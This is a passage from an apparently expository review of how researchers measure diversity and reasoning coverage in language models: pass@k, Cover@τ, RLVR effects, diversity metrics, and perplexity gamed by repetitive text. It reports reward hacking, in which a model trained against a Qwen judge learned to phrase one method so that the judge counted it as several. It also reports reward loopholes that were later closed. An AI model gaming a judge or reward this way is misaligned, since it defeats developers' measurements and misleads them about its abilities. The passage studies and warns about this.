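To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved but got right less than 5% of the time. On AIME they found one for five of six problems, which is a very small sample. Programming provides better evidence because code that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess, and the base models also overtook the trained ones on programming.

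A model judge could do this checking on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if its reasoning is also correct. But when *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning, the judges approved almost as many solutions as before. Two of the judges mostly responded to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed, even when both were wrong.

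### Cover@τ: how often is often enough?

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, set a minimum level of reliability instead. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the model's answers are correct. It distinguishes between the two models in the mathematics section that both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first is right half the time on every problem, while the second is always right on half of the problems and never right on the rest. The first model covers 100% of the problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8. The second covers 50% at both thresholds.

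If G(τ) is a model's Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ.

Pass@k is therefore an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and k sets the weights. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally. At k = 128, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.54%, so the score depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds.

Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several algorithms. They tested it on integration problems from the Reasoning Gym collection and on five kinds of problem from the OMEGA mathematics benchmark, in versions unlike the training problems. The KL-Cov algorithm penalises drift on selected tokens to keep the model's choices from narrowing.

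| Model | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On integration, GRPO ranks first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but falls behind PPO and KL-Cov at the higher threshold. All three trained models are well ahead of the starting model even at τ = 0.2. On one OMEGA task, the starting model has an advantage only at thresholds below about 1%, and that advantage is largely gone by 2.5%.

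This explains the crossover but does not settle who is right. A success rate below 1% may come from guessing or from a sound method that the model rarely uses. A rare success is useful when a program can check the answers, as it can for code or formal proofs, but Cover@0.2 does not count it.

Cover@τ can also reward a model for collapsing onto a single answer when the threshold τ is high, and penalise it when τ is low. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. At τ = 0.8 it fails the problem, while a collapsed copy that always gives the model's most common answer passes. If the model is right only 40% of the time, it passes at τ = 0.2, but the copy fails because the most common answer is now the wrong one.

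### Does training solve anything new?

Papers from 2026 have narrowed the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem on each pass. A problem that the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so more training on it can hardly raise that score but can still narrow the model's answers. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

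They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Some of this change must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% on OlympiadBench and raised it on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was lower than ordinary GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%. The results clearly show that RLVR need not shrink coverage, but three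 extra AIME problems are weak evidence that it expands it much.

Chen and colleagues also found that the base model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box, not just one in the usual place. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning after brief training therefore comes from better formatting.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for why studies disagree. In a small experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but coverage later fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. They argue that language models behave similarly. Training on hard problems lets a model solve new ones, but in mathematics and code, where the base model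 already solves many problems, forgetting can outweigh the gain. In unfamiliar domains the model has less to forget, so pass@k can rise.

Other results also suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model during pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which reinforcement learning took tool-using agents beyond what their base model could do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the question may have no single answer for all starting models. That seems right, so a fall in large-k scores is good evidence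 of lost coverage but poor evidence that the model learned nothing.

### When are two answers different?

Pass@k doesn't measure whether the correct answers differ from one another. Researchers use four main ways to decide that.

| Method | Two answers count as different if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | They share few word sequences | A paraphrase looks like a new idea |
| Embedding distance | Their embeddings are far apart | A shared topic and layout can hide a new idea |
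| Grouping by a model | A model judge puts them in different groups | The result depends on the judge |
| Verifier | A program identifies different solutions | Someone must define the kinds of solution in advance |

Self-BLEU compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same request, or with its other samples when there is no request, and averages the overlap. It is 1 when all the texts are identical. When a model groups answers by meaning, their spread across the groups is often reported as semantic entropy. To calculate it, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, used a language model to decide whether each of two answers implied the other, grouped those that did, and took the entropy of the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, equivalent to about 2.8 groups of equal size. Mutual implication suits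 factual statements better than fiction, because two stories with the same plot but different names don't imply each other.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures against human judgment. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether the two solutions in a pair, both correct answers to a mathematics problem, used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates rather than pure geometry. Two annotators judged each of the 80 pairs, and they agreed on 80% of them.

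Word overlap and embedding distance often did not match the annotators' judgments. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they restate the same conditions and present the answer in the same way. In the typical problem, 61% of the words overlapped, and both measures did worse where the overlap was greatest. Rewording caused the opposite error. After light changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs of solutions that used the same approach were further apart than unaltered pairs that used different approaches.

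For larger tests, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed. They then checked five measures, including two designed for mathematics, against these groups. All five could usually distinguish sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but did much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. The measures may therefore detect a total collapse in diversity but miss a gradual decline.

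### What happens when developers train on variety

These errors matter more once a measure becomes a training reward. Lee and colleagues trained models with ordinary GRPO and with methods that add a reward for varied answers, then counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem.

| Qwen2.5-3B | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
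| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| GRPO-style training with a reward for varied wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| The same with a reward for varied equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| The same with a reward from a model judge | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 |

Pass@32 rose in every case while the number of approaches fell, so a higher pass@k is not evidence that a model uses more approaches. Rewarding varied wording made the wording more varied late in training, but 80.6% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

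The last row used a smaller Qwen judge to group solutions by approach during training, which should have rewarded variety of approach. The number of approaches instead fell by 18% according to that judge, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The model had evidently learned to write solutions that used the same method but that the Qwen judge grouped separately. A measure that works for testing can therefore fail as a reward, and a judge kept out of training is needed to detect the failure.

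Using a variety of approaches has practical value. When Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions with the same average quality, the sets that used more approaches did better on pass@k, majority voting and selection by a scoring model.

ModeBench, described earlier, avoids judges by having a program identify each kind of solution, but few real tasks allow this. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead built a reference list by hand, sorting published human solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategies. Four leading models answered at least 95% of the problems correctly when asked for one solution. When asked for several strategies, they produced between 110 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 184 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) valid ones, including 50 that were not on the list. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets a single response from each against the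 combined work of an online community. But in a repeat test on 20 problems, the best model found only 39 of 55 human strategies across three runs.

### How repetitive text beats generative perplexity

The mathematics section described how Franca and Tong beat a trained model on generative perplexity, which is low when a scoring model finds the text predictable, with a program that cycles through 400 common tokens. On a second collection of text, a cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9. The reason is visible when the average surprise behind the score is split into two parts:

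average surprise = H(G) + KL(G‖R).

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output, and the second term is the generator's KL divergence from the scoring model. A generator can improve its score by matching the scoring model better or by producing less varied output.

Because of this risk, researchers often also report the entropy of the words within each text, which falls if a text repeats a few words. Franca and Tong show that this safeguard fails too. MAUVE, in the last column, compares a whole collection of generated texts with human ones, and its best possible score is 1.

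| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Cycle of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Random words, then the same words again | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

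The cycle has the highest word entropy of any source because each text contains 400 different tokens, even though all the texts are identical. Self-BLEU detects that they are identical, but it doesn't detect the program in the last row, which picks 512 tokens at random and then copies them. The scoring model can predict the second half from the first, so the program's meaningless text gets a better perplexity than seven of the eleven trained diffusion models, and its self-BLEU is close to that of real text.

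Franca and Tong therefore propose a profile of several measures. A model judge rates quality by comparing texts in pairs. Alongside these ratings, testers report word entropy within each text and the entropy at each position across texts, which is zero when all the texts are identical. They also report several measures of distance from human text. These should represent text in different ways, because changing the embedding model alone moved one generator from second place to ninth. One of the distance measures uses no embeddings and checks how well a compression program fitted to human text compresses the generated text, and vice versa.

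The results for CoBit-M show why the profile needs all its parts. The strongest judge ranked it third of the twelve trained generators, but it came last of the twelve on distance from human text, and its self-BLEU shows heavy repetition. It would have looked like a good choice on the judge's ratings alone. People who compared short extracts ranked it ninth, but that rank is very uncertain because there were only 300 comparisons in total.

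### Keeping noise from winning

A measure that counts only differences between answers would score random words highest. To prevent this, a measure must give worthless answers little or no credit. NoveltyBench adds up the quality of each new answer, and PCMD ignores incorrect answers. Adding a variety score to a quality score is less safe because high variety can make up for low quality.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) give a story no credit for variety until it passes a quality threshold. Their quality score is the average of three checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks about itself. A variety score, also up to 1, covers genre, style, tone and names. Suppose eight stories fail all three checks but differ completely. Simply adding the two scores could give each story 0 + 1 = 1, the same as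 eight identical stories that pass every check. With the threshold, the failed stories score 0. Texts that are malformed or far too short score −1.

They also closed some smaller loopholes with a cap that stops the model from raising its reward by filling a story with names, and a penalty that stops it from writing shorter stories. On two open models, the method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average over alternatives without lowering overall quality. Distance between embeddings also rose, although the reward didn't include it. This is reassuring because a model judge assigned the genres, styles and tones, and Lee and colleagues showed how a model can learn to exploit such a judge.

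Ahmed and colleagues run each model at several temperatures and plot quality against variety instead of combining the two scores. They count a method as better only if it gives more variety at the same quality. Their own method, which samples a few keywords at a high temperature and then writes the answer at a lower one, improved this trade-off. The plot needs no arbitrary weights, but it doesn't rank two methods overall when their curves cross.

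### Cost and adoption

Pass@k is now standard in research on reinforcement learning, although mostly at small k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because larger ones reward repeated guessing and make models harder to tell apart. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8 to save computation. Both choices are reasonable, but a test that stops at 8 may miss the point where the base model catches up with the trained one.

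Large-k tests take a lot of computation. Drawing 256 answers to each of 500 problems requires 128,000 answers, where pass@1 could use 500. Under Chen and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, those 128,000 answers could total 524 million tokens for one model on one benchmark. NoveltyBench needs only 11,000 answers per model. Identifying strategies also takes expert time. Yang and colleagues had two models label 924 solutions, and people then had to settle 184 disagreements. Others had already built the list of human strategies.

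Cost can't fully explain why public rankings leave out variety. Artificial Analysis already averages repeated attempts on several tests, so it could report pass@3 or pass@5 from those attempts at almost no extra cost. It is unclear how often developers measure variety privately before they release a model.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about models from around 2024, argues that nobody pushes for tests that penalise mode collapse because programming is a more lucrative market than fiction or poetry and laboratory staff understand it better. It proposes cheap automated tests, such as asking a model for random words until it repeats itself, or having it repeatedly expand a summary into a story and summarise the story until the text stops changing. The random-word test would need a safeguard, because a random word generator would score very well on it.

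A single number is also easier to use. With a profile or a pair of crossing curves, someone choosing a model has to decide how much variety matters. Even Dragoi and colleagues, who object to reducing a model's reliability to one value of pass@k, summarise their Cover@τ curves in a single score for each algorithm. The score is the average area by which an algorithm's curve exceeds those of its rivals, so adding another algorithm to the comparison could change the order of the others.
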